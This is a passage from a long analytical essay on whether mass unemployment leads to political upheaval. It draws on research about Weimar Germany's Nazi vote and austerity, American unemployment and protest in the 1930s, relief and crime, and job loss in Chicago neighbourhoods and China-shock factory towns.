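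Comparing districts gives more information, but it can mislead. If the Nazis did better where unemployment was higher, the unemployed may have voted for them, or shopkeepers there may have done so because their customers had no money. King and colleagues kept each estimate within the range that was arithmetically possible and used the differences between districts to choose the most likely value in that range. They divided the districts into six sets by religion and unemployment and estimated each set separately, to avoid comparing Catholic villages with Protestant cities.

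These estimates involve a good deal of guesswork. For each district, the researchers had to estimate 30 numbers (five occupations, each with six possible choices) from 11 known totals. They say they "cannot offer any definitive answers" about who voted for Hitler. They also had to use occupations from the 1933 census for every election, so a man who lost his job in 1931 and was still out of work in 1933 counts as unemployed in 1928.

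### The jobless leaned left

King and colleagues found that most groups moved towards the Nazis by about as much as the country as a whole, as usually happens when a party surges. The slump had badly hurt the two groups that departed from this average.

The unemployed gave the Nazis less support than the average voter did. They turned more to the Communists, especially in Catholic districts, while in Protestant districts many also chose the Social Democrats. King and colleagues explain this by what each party offered. The Nazis stressed private property and enterprise and talked about reviving the economy as a whole, whereas the Communists promised help to the jobless. The Reichstag's records, the Reichstagsprotokolle, show that in 1932 Communist deputies moved to give benefits to every unemployed person for as long as they were out of work, with no means test, and to reverse the cuts made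 by all the recent governments.

The Nazis drew their most disproportionate support from people who had become poorer in the slump but were at little risk of unemployment. These were self-employed people such as shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers, along with domestic employees and relatives who helped in a family business. A shopkeeper in a slump usually keeps his shop but earns much less from it, and unemployment insurance does not help him. King and colleagues estimate that in Protestant districts with high unemployment, 75% of self-employed people voted Nazi in 1930 and more than 90% in July 1932.

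The second figure is hard to believe. It is a share of everyone eligible to vote, and about a fifth of eligible Germans stayed at home or chose small parties that July, so it would mean that almost no shopkeepers or craftsmen in those districts did either. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size. In Catholic districts with high unemployment, the self-employed voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, an exception the researchers could not explain.

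Religion divided voters more clearly. King and colleagues estimate that 44% of Protestants and 16% of Catholics supported the Nazis. The margin of error is only a point or two, because splitting voters into two groups leaves much less to estimate. Catholic farm workers and domestic employees mostly stayed with the Centre Party, whose local welfare programmes were tied to the Church. Priests told people not to vote Nazi, and the Nazis' farm policy was poorly suited to the small farms of the Catholic south and west.

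The researchers also estimated how people changed their votes between 1930 and July 1932. In Protestant districts, only 1% or 2% of Communist voters went over to the Nazis. About half of those who had abstained or backed a small party in 1930 did. This is evidence against the idea that desperate voters swung from one extreme to the other.

The Nazis depended little on unemployed voters. In July 1932, 31.1% of the electorate voted for the party. If unemployed people had voted Nazi at that rate, they would have supplied 5.6 of those 31.1 percentage points, and they seem to have voted Nazi at a lower rate. Without any unemployed voters, the party would still have had the support of more than a quarter of the electorate.

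### Austerity and the Nazi vote

The government's response to unemployment may have helped Hitler even if the unemployed did not elect him. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues tested this with results from about a hundred cities and a thousand districts in the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. They compared changes in each city's public spending with changes in its Nazi vote, allowing for unemployment and local economic conditions. Districts did not publish their spending, so for these they used the rise in the average tax rate.

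Across the study's main tests, one standard deviation more austerity was associated with a Nazi vote between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a place from the average. For the Nazi vote, it was about ten percentage points in a sample of 229 towns in March 1933, so the effect would be roughly two and a half to five points. Cuts in health and welfare spending mattered most.

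Places with the deepest cuts may also have had the deepest slumps, which could explain the Nazi gains there. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues' best answer to this problem is to compare neighbouring districts across state borders. Germany's federal states set their own budgets within limits, so two districts with similar farms, factories and churches could face different cuts because a border ran between them. Across more than a thousand such pairs, the Nazis gained more on the side with more austerity, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in one test and a little under in another. But some states also policed the Nazis harder than others, so austerity may not explain the whole gap.

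The evidence on how austerity affected voters is weaker. In about fifty large cities, death rates rose more where health spending fell more, and the Nazi vote rose more where death rates did. Accounting for deaths reduced the apparent effect of the spending cuts by a third. The researchers read this as a sign that suffering drove the votes, but call it only suggestive.

Comparing places also isn't enough to estimate austerity's total effect on the national vote. The Nazis rose to 18.3% of the vote in September 1930, almost half of their July 1932 share, only seven weeks after the first decree. Few voters could have felt the cuts by then, though expecting them may have been enough to sway some people.

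Austerity also put people out of work. Ettmeier and colleagues used monthly figures for the federal budget, output and unemployment to estimate what would have happened without the five decrees. They conclude that the decrees reduced output per person by more than 4% and raised unemployment by 1.94 million. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because total output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932. Austerity would have caused less than a fifth of that fall but nearly half of the rise in unemployment since 1928, so the unemployment estimate may be too high. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl had earlier found that the budget had much smaller effects on output.

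German historians have long disputed whether Brüning could have done anything else. Knut Borchardt argued in 1979 that the state was too heavily in debt to have an alternative, while Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich thought it had more freedom to act. Brüning also had a political motive, since he wanted to end the reparations Germany still owed for the First World War. In his memoirs he wrote that "from the disease we could create our weapon", and many historians think he deepened the slump partly to show Germany's creditors that the country could not pay.

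### Clubs, choirs and recruits

According to the theories of "mass society" developed by Hannah Arendt and others, dictators recruit lonely people whom modern life has cut off from their communities. Jobless people who have left their clubs, like many in Marienthal, would be ideal recruits, and towns with a rich social life should resist. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, tested this on 229 German towns and cities. They counted 22,127 associations in surviving city directories from the 1920s and compared the number per inhabitant with the rate at which people joined the Nazi party. Nearly half of the associations were sports or gymnastics clubs, choirs or animal breeders' societies.

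Contrary to the theory, more people joined the Nazi Party in towns with more clubs. From 1925 to January 1933, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined in towns with an above-average number of clubs, compared with about 28 in the rest. This was true of chess and hiking clubs as well as veterans' clubs. Members could recruit others in their clubs. In the university town of Marburg, Emil Wissner, a salesman who had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904, joined the party in 1929 and won over many of his fellow club members.

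Nationalist towns might have had both more clubs and more Nazis without the clubs having any effect. Satyanath and colleagues therefore looked for an older source of the differences in club numbers and found one in the 1848 revolution. Towns that sent delegates to its democratic congresses, where the revolution's left wing met, still had more clubs eighty years later, so their clubs probably did not grow out of sympathies that would later favour Hitler.

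Relative to the party's vote, clubs mattered most while the party was small. Towns with one standard deviation more clubs gave the Nazis an extra 0.9 points of the vote in 1928, when the party averaged 3.4% in these towns, and an extra 1.4 points in March 1933, when it averaged 40%. By 1933 most people knew a Nazi whether or not they belonged to a club. The share of people unemployed in a town did not significantly predict how many joined the party.

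Social ties did not always help the Nazis, however. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the federal states by how stable their governments had been since 1918. Clubs and Nazi recruitment were strongly correlated in the unstable states, but there was no link in the stable states outside Prussia and only a weak one in Prussia, the largest state. Prussia had the same prime minister, the Social Democrat Otto Braun, for nearly the whole period. His government banned party uniforms in public and for long periods barred Hitler from speaking. Outside Prussia, the stable and unstable groups each contained only about fifty towns, so the contrast rests on few cases.

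The Catholic Church is the other exception. Satyanath and colleagues left religious associations out of their count, but King and colleagues' results suggest that the Church's network of parishes, charities and schools kept many poor people from voting for the Nazis. Clubs and the Church both gave people company, but the Church was also committed to a rival party, while a gymnastics club would usually admit anyone and let him talk politics. Social cohesion seems to have protected democracy only where somebody with authority in the group opposed the Nazis, or where the state kept them in check.

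This complicates the fear that extremists will easily recruit jobless people. The unemployed of Marienthal had mostly stopped going to the places where a recruiter like Wissner would have met them. Lazarsfeld's suggestion that Hitler won over unemployed men by housing them in barracks could still be right, since a private army needs only a small fraction of several million people. His suggestion cannot be tested with the voting estimates or the membership figures, because they don't show how many of the party's storm troopers, the SA, had been out of work.

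### Street violence and the appointment of Hitler

The SA and the Communists' Red Front fought each other in the streets. *Crisis Years*, a page in the archive German History in Documents and Images, describes the election campaign of June and July 1932 as the most brutal in German history, with armed battles between the two sides. But the violence had begun before the slump. On May Day 1929, Communists marched in Berlin in defiance of a police ban, and Satyanath and colleagues report that 19 workers died in the clashes.

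The Prussian police were the main force restraining both sides until July 1932, when Papen's national government removed Braun's cabinet and took control of Prussia. The Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000 men, and officers who ran a war game that year concluded that the SA had a good chance of winning a civil war. This alarmed General Kurt von Schleicher, the army's most powerful political figure, who began looking for Nazis he could compromise with.

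The Nazis' election results were by then getting worse. According to Weimarer Republik's online chronology *The Weimar Republic*, Papen had begun funding public works and giving tax credits to firms that hired, although his September decree let employers cut wages if they took on more workers. The Allies had agreed to end reparations, and the economy was showing signs of recovery. In September the Communists moved to repeal Papen's decrees, and he dissolved the Reichstag. In the November election the Nazis' share of the vote fell by 4.2 percentage points. King and colleagues estimate that most of those lost voters stayed at home.

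Even so, no democratic majority was possible, because the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to end the republic, together held just over half the seats. Jobless voters helped cause this deadlock by adding to the Communists' gains, which left fewer deputies to support a democratic government. Papen had almost no support in the Reichstag either. Schleicher replaced him as chancellor in December, failed to split the Nazis, and lasted less than two months.

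On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, in a coalition with the conservative German National People's Party. Papen, who had negotiated the arrangement, became vice-chancellor. The conservatives held most of the cabinet posts and expected to control Hitler. No election result forced this decision, since the Nazis had won a third of the vote and were losing ground. Hindenburg could have kept appointing chancellors who ruled by decree, or dissolved the Reichstag again without first putting Hitler in charge of the police. Both options also carried risks, given the strength of the SA.

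In March 1933 the Nazis won 44% of the vote and their conservative partners 8%. Later that month, with the Communist deputies in jail or in hiding, the Reichstag passed a law allowing the cabinet to legislate without it.

### What unemployment itself contributed

Unemployment affected German politics mostly through people who were not unemployed themselves. The unemployed did not vote Hitler in or revolt to put him in power. Unemployment cut deeply into the sales of shopkeepers, who turned to the Nazis in large numbers, and it strengthened the Communists, whose promise to take over private property may have frightened the same shopkeepers further. It also overwhelmed an insurance scheme built for 700,000 people, and the dispute over the cost brought down the last majority government.

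The local evidence on unemployment is mixed. In some of Galofré-Vilà and colleagues' comparisons of cities, the Nazis gained more where unemployment rose more. In others, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. When they compared districts, using unemployment figures for whole states, the Nazis gained less where unemployment rose more. Such comparisons miss any effect unemployment had on the whole country at once, such as making every voter fear for the future.

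The Nazis probably could not have grown from 3% of the vote to 37% in four years without the slump. But besides unemployment, the slump brought falling prices, bankruptcies, a banking crisis and wage cuts, which hurt many people who never lost their jobs. The Germans who organised most effectively against the republic were mostly not unemployed. The United States lost a similar share of its jobs in the same years but kept its constitution. Germany's republic was only eleven years old when the slump began, many of its leading conservatives did not want to save it, and it could no longer borrow abroad after 1930. These conditions are close to those Goldstone considers necessary for a revolution.

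Disorder had broken out in Germany by the summer of 1932, and the democratic regime failed in early 1933. About 5.6 million people, or one worker in five, were unemployed in 1932. Fewer than two-fifths of them were entitled to unemployment benefit, which had fallen to little more than half its earlier level. The others lived on means-tested crisis support, municipal poor relief or help from their families.

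## The United States in the 1930s: a quarter out of work and no change of regime

The United States lost about as large a share of its jobs as Germany and took much longer to get them back. Unemployment passed 15% in 1931 and was still close to 15% in 1940. Yet elections went ahead on schedule, and no party that wanted to abolish the constitution came close to power. Lipset, in *Roosevelt and the Protest of the 1930s*, judged that the economic breakdown was worst in Germany and the United States, and that its only political effect in America was apparently that the Democrats replaced the Republicans as the dominant party.

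### Who counted as unemployed

The standard unemployment figures come from the economist Stanley Lebergott. For the years before the monthly survey, he estimated the labour force and subtracted his estimate of the number of people in work. The errors could be large. A census in November 1937 found 11 million people who were out of work or on government relief projects, about two million more than Lebergott would have expected from his series (*Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954*, 1957).

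From 1933 the federal government hired millions of jobless people to build roads, schools and parks on work relief projects. Lebergott counted these people as unemployed. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, argued that they had jobs and recalculated the unemployment rate with them counted as employed.

| | Without ordinary work (millions) | Of these, on federal work relief (millions) | Unemployment rate, standard series | Unemployment rate, relief workers counted as employed |
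|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1930 | 4.3 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 1931 | 8.0 | 0 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1932 | 12.1 | 0 | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| 1933 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 25.2% | 24.3% |
| 1934 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| 1935 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| 1936 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| 1937 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| 1938 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 19.1% | 12.5% |
| 1939 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 17.2% | 11.3% |
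| 1940 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 14.6% | 9.6% |

Lebergott wanted to measure the lack of regular work, and he contrasted his approach with German practice in the 1930s, which classed men in labour camps as employed. Darby replied that relief workers did 24 to 40 hours a week for about half the average full-time worker's annual earnings, and that someone who has taken such a job has stopped searching. Today's official definition would count them as employed. Darby was also defending a theory that economies return to full employment if nothing new disturbs them, and his lower series makes the recovery look faster.

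Both series are useful for judging how much joblessness a society can bear. The standard one is closer to the number of people displaced, since it includes everyone whom ordinary employers had not rehired, while Darby's is closer to the number with no work at all. The difference hardly matters in 1933, the worst year, when about one worker in four was jobless by either measure. Lebergott put the figure at 35% of employees, leaving out farmers and the self-employed. Skocpol (1980) notes that unemployment on this scale disappeared only when the country mobilised for the Second World War.

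### Marches, farm blockades and strikes

On 6 March 1930, the Communist Party organised demonstrations of the unemployed in cities across the country, and in New York the police charged the crowd. Over the next three years, local councils of the unemployed occupied relief offices and carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes. In March 1932, police and company guards in Dearborn, Michigan, fired on several thousand people marching to a Ford factory to ask for jobs and killed four of them.

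The best-known protest of the period was the Bonus Army. Congress had promised veterans of the First World War a bonus payable in 1945, and in the early summer of 1932 some 20,000 of them camped in Washington to demand it at once. According to American Heritage's *To Be Jobless In America*, a newspaper correspondent called them an "army of bewilderment". When the Senate voted the bonus down, the crowd outside the Capitol sang "America" at their leader's suggestion and went back to their camp. In late July the police killed two veterans in a scuffle over occupied buildings, and President Herbert Hoover ordered in the army. General Douglas MacArthur's troops drove the veterans out with tear gas and burned the camp. The soldiers had obeyed an order to act against veterans of their own army, which suggests that the government was in little danger.

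Farmers' protests went further than those of the jobless. In August 1932 farmers blocked roads into Sioux City, Iowa, to keep food off the market and raise its price. At foreclosure sales, neighbours frightened off other buyers, bid a few cents for a family's livestock and handed the animals back. In April 1933 a crowd at Le Mars, Iowa, dragged a judge out of his courtroom and put a rope round his neck because he would not promise to stop foreclosures. The governor sent in the National Guard. Like Germany's shopkeepers, these farmers still had property to lose. They also won laws delaying foreclosures in Iowa and several other states.

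American Heritage attributes much of the decade's violence to strikes, and so to people who had jobs. In 1934, strikes shut down the port of San Francisco, trucking in Minneapolis and hundreds of textile mills, and people died in all three strikes. The jobless could have broken strikes by taking the strikers' places, but in Toledo, Ohio, an unemployed league organised by followers of the Marxist A. J. Muste joined the pickets outside a car-parts factory. National Guardsmen killed two people there. Toledo fits the view of Tilly and of McCarthy and Zald that the jobless act when somebody organises them.

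The authorities in some places lost control of a street or a courthouse for a few hours or days. But the country had no armed movement like the Nazi SA, and the police and the army stayed loyal. In November 1932, with more than 12 million people out of work, the Communist candidate for president won 102,000 votes and the Socialist fewer than 900,000, together about 2.5% of the total.

American workers were not simply docile. LAWCHA's *The Radicalism of Working Class Americans* (2023), an essay from a labour history association, disputes the idea that they were and cites scholars who have found as much class conflict in American history as in Western Europe's. The strikes of the 1930s also count against that idea. But strikes are evidence about people who had an employer to fight, and most of the unemployed did not.

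### Why most of the jobless stayed quiet

American Heritage summarises what sociologists, doctors and journalists saw when they interviewed the American unemployed at length. People searched feverishly for work, then grew discouraged, and after some months most became apathetic or settled into a very narrow life. Shame was more common than anger. In 1934 the sociologist E. W. Bakke watched a Communist speaker in New Haven urge a May Day crowd to march on city hall, and only a handful followed. When Bakke later posed as a Communist, unemployed men told him that Communists were crazy or traitors.

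Such accounts depend on whom the observer met. Schlozman and Verba (1977), in *Unemployment, Class Consciousness, and Radical Politics*, looked for firmer evidence in a 1939 Roper poll. They compared the unemployed with people in different kinds of work to see whether hardship had made them identify with a class, and whether those who did wanted radical policies. The survey largely confirmed the conventional wisdom. The jobless were more inclined than better-off people to want help from the government, but few of them saw politics as a conflict between classes, and belief that a person could still get ahead had survived ten years of slump.

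The survey has two weaknesses. Pollsters in the 1930s chose interviewees to fill quotas and tended to miss the poorest people. And by 1939 the government had been providing relief for six years, so the answers cannot show what the unemployed had thought in 1932, when they had much less help and more reason to be angry. Still, the findings suggest why joblessness may not lead to revolt. In Gurr's terms, these people had lost a great deal they had expected to have, but many blamed themselves and so had no target for their anger.

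Piven and Cloward, in *The unemployed workers' movement*, agree that most of the poor suffered in silence, and they blame this partly on the relief system. Local officials treated people on relief so badly that others would do almost anything to avoid going on it. But Piven and Cloward think the minority who did protest achieved a great deal. They argue that the poor have little to bargain with except the trouble they can cause, and that officials make concessions to stop it. In 1931, for example, Chicago suspended evictions after police killed three people in a crowd resisting an eviction.

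Piven and Cloward also argue that the movement lost its force when its leaders turned to building a national organisation. The Workers' Alliance, which united the main unemployed groups in the mid-1930s, spent its effort on lobbying in Washington, and the local disruption that had frightened officials died away. This contradicts McCarthy and Zald, who argue that deprived groups gain influence through organisation and outside patrons.

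The evidence that protest won concessions is stronger for cities than for the federal government. Relief spending per head in large cities more than quadrupled between 1930 and 1932, before federal money arrived. But unemployment nearly tripled over the same two years, so need could explain much of the rise. The much larger federal programmes followed an election landslide, the exhaustion of city budgets and four years of slump as well as protest, so the effect of protest is hard to isolate. Kerbo and Shaffer, in *Lower Class Insurgency and the Political Process* (1992), counted newspaper reports of protests by the unemployed between 1890 and 1940 and concluded that a change in the political environment had been key to the extensive protest they found. If so, officials' sympathy may have been as much a cause of protest as a result of it.

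### Relief before and after 1933

In 1932, cities, states and charities were still responsible for almost all relief. Johnson, Kantor and Fishback (2007), in *Striking at the Roots of Crime*, put average relief spending in 114 large cities that year at $7.42 per resident, in 1935 prices. If a tenth of the residents were unemployed, as in the country as a whole, that was about $75 a year for each jobless person, or less than a month's average pay. The actual amount was probably lower, since many people on relief were too old or ill to work. The unemployed therefore stayed mostly quiet through the worst year of protest with very little public aid, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that benefits alone kept the peace. Many were living on savings or with relatives, and a presidential election was coming.

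Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, and by 1934 the federal government was paying for 79% of all relief, up from 2% in 1932. Relief spending per resident reached $19.70 in 1934 and peaked above $28 in 1938. Local officials estimated a family's needs based on its size, subtracted its income, and paid the difference in cash, goods or wages for relief work, though they often paid less when money ran short. From 1935 the Works Progress Administration, the largest work relief agency, gave jobs to those who could work, while states and cities supported most of those who could not. A typical family on relief never received more than 42% of a manufacturing worker's annual wage, while families in Marienthal lived on a quarter of normal wages.

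Roosevelt said in 1939 that relief had "struck at the very roots of crime". Johnson and colleagues tested this on 81 cities between 1930 and 1940, using police reports to the FBI. A poor city might have both more relief and more crime, so they asked whether crime in a city fell further below its own trend in years when its relief rose more than other cities' did. They also allowed for police spending, employment, retail sales, infant deaths, the weather and whether alcohol was legal.

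A 10% increase in relief spending was associated with a fall of about 1.5% in property crime (theft, burglary, robbery and car theft). Each extra dollar per resident was associated with 13.6 fewer property crimes per 100,000 people. At that rate, the increase in relief between 1932 and 1934 would have prevented about 167 crimes per 100,000 people, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Relief cost about $94,000 per crime prevented, in 2000 prices, which is very expensive as a way of fighting crime, but preventing crime was only a side benefit. Jobs had a larger effect, as a 1% rise in a state's employment was associated with a fall of about 1% in property crime.

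The kind of relief seems to have mattered too. Work relief had about 2.6 times the effect of direct relief, which people received without working, and the effect of direct relief was not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a man with a relief job had less time to steal. But direct relief went mostly to people who could not work, such as widows and the elderly, who commit few burglaries. The same money might have had a larger effect if it had gone to unemployed young men. In the 35 mostly mid-sized cities that reported crimes every year, the two kinds of relief had about the same effect.

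Officials may also have sent more relief to places where crime was rising, which would hide some of the benefit. Johnson and colleagues therefore used changes in relief unrelated to local crime, such as those that came when very wet months stopped outdoor projects. These estimates were less precise and showed a somewhat larger effect on property crime as a whole than before, but only the falls in burglary and serious assault were clearly more than chance.

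### Death rates fell

Death rates did not rise in the slump. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) compared American death rates with economic growth from 1920 to 1940 and found that mortality tended to peak in boom years such as 1923, 1929 and 1936–37. It fell in 1921, 1930–33 and 1938, when the economy shrank. Life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1933. The pattern held at all ages and for every major cause of death examined except suicide. Possible reasons include that people in a boom work longer hours, sleep less, drink and smoke more, and have more accidents.

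A slump may not save lives, however. Life expectancy was already rising before 1929, and in the early 1930s it grew about as much as the earlier trend predicted, except among non-white Americans, who gained more. *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, describes a study that compared cities by how many of their banks had failed. More bank failures were associated with more suicides and fewer road deaths, but had no significant effect on 30 other causes of death.

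The suicide rate reached 21.9 per 100,000 in 1932, the highest on record, according to *The Recent Rise of Suicide Mortality in the United States*. It had already risen from 13.4 in 1920 during the prosperous 1920s, and the slump accelerated the rise. Even in 1932, suicides made up less than 2% of deaths.

These are averages for whole cities or the whole country, where three-quarters of workers still had jobs. The averages could have improved even if the unemployed were dying younger, provided everyone else benefited enough from quieter roads and shorter hours. The figures therefore rule out a general collapse in health but provide little evidence about the health of the unemployed.

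### Which countries turned to extremists

Germany and the United States differed in so many ways that comparing the two alone cannot show which difference mattered. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2012) covers 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. It compares the total vote for parties that wanted to overthrow the political system with economic growth and each country's history. The study measures hard times by total output, so it bears only indirectly on unemployment.

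The average vote for fascist and similar parties rose from about 1% before the slump to a peak of about 7% after it. Communists gained much less, and their vote had no clear link to economic growth. De Bromhead and colleagues blame this partly on the Communist strategy, adopted after 1928, of treating social democrats as the main enemy.

Once other conditions were taken into account, low growth over three years had a consistent effect on the fascist vote, but a single year of falling output did not. After 1929, the fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points in countries that had been democracies before 1914 and by about 10.6 points in the others, or 5.9 without Germany. Where fascists already had seats in parliament, their vote rose by 7.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 where they had none. It also rose more in countries that had lost the First World War, by about eight points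 even without Germany, compared with 2.5 elsewhere. Electoral rules that kept small parties out of parliament also seem to have helped limit the fascist vote, though this result was less consistent.

The exceptions were sometimes large. Belgium had been on the winning side and had no fascists in parliament in 1929, yet fascists won 18.6% of the vote there in 1936. The conditions also overlapped, since old democracies were seldom on the losing side, and 28 countries are too few to separate their effects fully. The slump alone explains only part of what happened. A fall in growth as bad as Germany's between 1928 and 1932 predicts a rise of 4.7 points in the fascist vote, or 7.8 in a country with no democracy before 1914, but the Nazis gained about 35 points.

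The United States had the long slump but none of the other conditions. It had a very old constitution (though the southern states kept most Black citizens from voting), it had won the First World War, and it had no fascists in Congress. De Bromhead and colleagues record no extremist vote there before or after 1929. Canada and Australia, where the slump was also severe, had no fascist vote either.

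In November 1932, after three years of slump, American voters could also replace the governing party with one that accepted the constitution and had not governed during the crisis. Germany's largest democratic parties had all either served in government during the slump or tolerated Brüning's decrees. Lipset attributes the weakness of radical movements in America to forces that had long discouraged class politics there, but Roosevelt's policies probably helped as well. He expanded relief while Germany had cut it, and he adopted enough of his radical rivals' ideas, such as old-age pensions and higher taxes on the rich, to leave them few supporters. Huey Long, the Louisiana senator who promised to share out the nation's wealth, might have been a serious challenger in 1936, but an assassin killed him in 1935. The third party that inherited some of his followers won less than 2% of the vote.

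The United States had widespread withdrawal and local disorder in the 1930s, but its regime did not fail. In 1933, 12.8 million people, or one worker in four, had no ordinary job, and in 1940 there were still 8.1 million. At first the unemployed lived on savings, help from relatives, charity and meagre local relief. From 1933 the federal government paid for most relief, and by 1936 it employed about 3.7 million of the unemployed at roughly half the average worker's earnings.

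## American cities and factory towns since the 1970s: job loss that did not reverse

Unlike in the 1930s, the United States has usually had plenty of jobs since the 1970s, but some neighbourhoods and towns that lost their factories have gone decades without recovering. Many of their residents have lived with near-permanent joblessness in a rich and stable country.

### Bronzeville, Chicago

In 1945 the sociologists St. Clair Drake and Horace Cayton published a study of Bronzeville, a group of three neighbouring areas on Chicago's South Side. Racial discrimination confined most Black Chicagoans to districts like this, and many were poor, but most adults had jobs. *When Work Disappears* (Wilson, 1996) follows the same areas to 1990. In a typical week, 69% of males aged 14 and over worked in 1950 and 64% in 1960, but only 37% of males aged 16 and over did in 1990. The fall would be larger if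 the 1990 figure included 14- and 15-year-olds. Among all adults in 1990, four in ten worked in Douglas, one in three in Washington Park and one in four in Grand Boulevard. The unemployment rate does not capture much of this decline, as Wilson points out in *Jobless Poverty*.

Wilson blames several changes that happened together. Factories that had hired men with little schooling closed or moved to the suburbs, which people without cars could hardly reach. The federal government had withheld mortgage finance from inner-city neighbourhoods and built huge public housing projects there, and after 1980 it cut spending on cities. Working- and middle-class Black families moved out. The three areas lost about two-thirds of their population between 1950 and 1990, and those who stayed were poorer and less likely to work.

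The people who left had supported the shops, churches and schools, which became harder to keep going without them. North Lawndale, on Chicago's West Side, lost two giant factories and the headquarters of the retailer Sears. By the mid-1980s its 66,000 residents had one bank and one supermarket, but 99 licensed bars and liquor stores.

Wilson's central distinction is between poor neighbourhoods where most adults work and those where most do not. In the Bronzeville of 1950, people organised their days around work, and workers could tell friends about openings. Where most adults are jobless, few residents can recommend a neighbour to an employer, and young people may grow up without expecting regular work. Some turn to illegal income, which further weakens their ties to ordinary jobs. Wilson links joblessness on this scale to gang violence, drug dealing and the break-up of families. His argument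 resembles Jahoda's account of what a job provides besides pay, applied to a neighbourhood.

### Objections to Wilson

The real value of cash welfare fell from the early 1970s, while joblessness in these neighbourhoods kept rising. This is evidence against the political scientist Charles Murray's 1980s argument that welfare had made it rational for poor people to avoid work and marriage.

The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton put more weight on segregation. If a city confines its Black residents to a few districts, any rise in Black poverty will concentrate there, even if no better-off families leave. National census data support only part of Wilson's account. By 1990 more than 40% of working-age Black men in low-income Black neighbourhoods had no job, and the loss of urban factory work helps to explain why. The data do not support the idea that employment fell because jobs moved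 to the suburbs or because other Black residents left.

Wilson's account of marriage also seems only partly right. He argued that women were less willing to marry men without steady work, and a survey of fathers in Chicago's poor neighbourhoods found that those with jobs were about twice as likely to marry the mother of their first child. But marriage declined among Black men with jobs too. The sociologists Robert Mare and Christopher Winship estimated that falling employment explained only about a fifth of the decline in marriage among young Black men since 1960.

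Crime did not follow joblessness closely. Murders in Chicago fell from more than 900 in 1992 to about 450 in 2004, although employment in its poorest neighbourhoods had not recovered nearly as much. Imprisonment probably accounts for some of the fall. State and federal prisons held about 200,000 people in 1972 and 1.6 million in 2009, many of them men from jobless neighbourhoods.

Riots followed job loss even less. The largest wave of riots in Black neighbourhoods came between 1965 and 1968, when the national economy was booming and most men in places like Bronzeville probably still had work. Police conduct often set off these riots. The Los Angeles riot of 1992, in which more than 60 people died, took place in districts that had lost many factories, but it began when a jury acquitted the police officers who had beaten Rodney King. Most jobless neighbourhoods did not riot that year. Tilly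 would have expected this, since people in Wilson's neighbourhoods had lost many of the institutions through which they might have organised.

### Measuring the China shock

The next large wave of local job loss hit factory towns, many of them mostly white. China's exports grew rapidly in the 1990s and even faster after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Many economists expected American workers who lost their jobs to find new ones or move. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) tested this on 722 "commuting zones", clusters of counties within which people live and work.

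Commuting zones differed in how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, calculated each zone's exposure in three steps:

1. For each industry, divide the growth in imports from China by the initial size of the American market for its goods.
2. Multiply the result by the share of the zone's workers in that industry.
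3. Add up the results for all industries.

Suppose 20% of a town's workers make furniture and the rest work in shops, schools and hospitals. If Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 20% of the American furniture market, the town's exposure is 0.2 × 20, or 4 percentage points.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would help American factories as well. To separate China's growing capacity from American demand, Autor, Dorn and Hanson predicted each industry's imports from China's sales to eight other rich countries. This method works if demand in those countries did not move in step with American demand.

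North Hickory, North Carolina, had 378,000 people in 2000, and 43% of its working-age population worked in manufacturing, compared with about 11% nationally. Only 16% of its working-age adults had a degree. Between 2000 and 2012 its exposure to Chinese imports rose by 4.4 points, or about 3.7 points a decade. Across the country, each extra point of exposure per decade lowered the share of working-age people with a job by about 1.7 points by 2019, and by about 2.5 points in areas with few graduates. These estimates imply that North Hickory's employment rate fell by about six to nine points more than in a similar place with no rise in Chinese imports.

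Raleigh-Cary, in the same state, had exposure of 3.4 points, but 34% of its adults had degrees and only 17% worked in factories. Well-educated zones like it also lost manufacturing jobs, but their overall employment rates had recovered by the late 2010s, partly because people left. Each point of exposure reduced the working-age population of these zones by about 9%, but had no measurable effect on population in less educated zones.

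### Benefits, marriage and votes

Few displaced workers relied on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal scheme for people who lose jobs to foreign trade. Autor and colleagues found that in exposed zones the rise in disability payments was more than thirty times as large as the rise in this aid. Trade assistance is temporary, but most people who go on disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die. By 2019, Autor and colleagues report, Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance schemes, made up most of the extra transfers. Aid limited to poor families hardly rose, and transfers as a whole replaced only a small part of the lost income.

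In 2019 the three economists used Wilson's title, *When Work Disappears*, for a paper on families. They found that trade shocks to industries that employed mostly men reduced marriage and births, and increased the share of children living with a poor single parent. This supports Wilson's view of marriage in a different population. The method was also better, because the researchers could compare places that lost men's jobs with places that lost women's.

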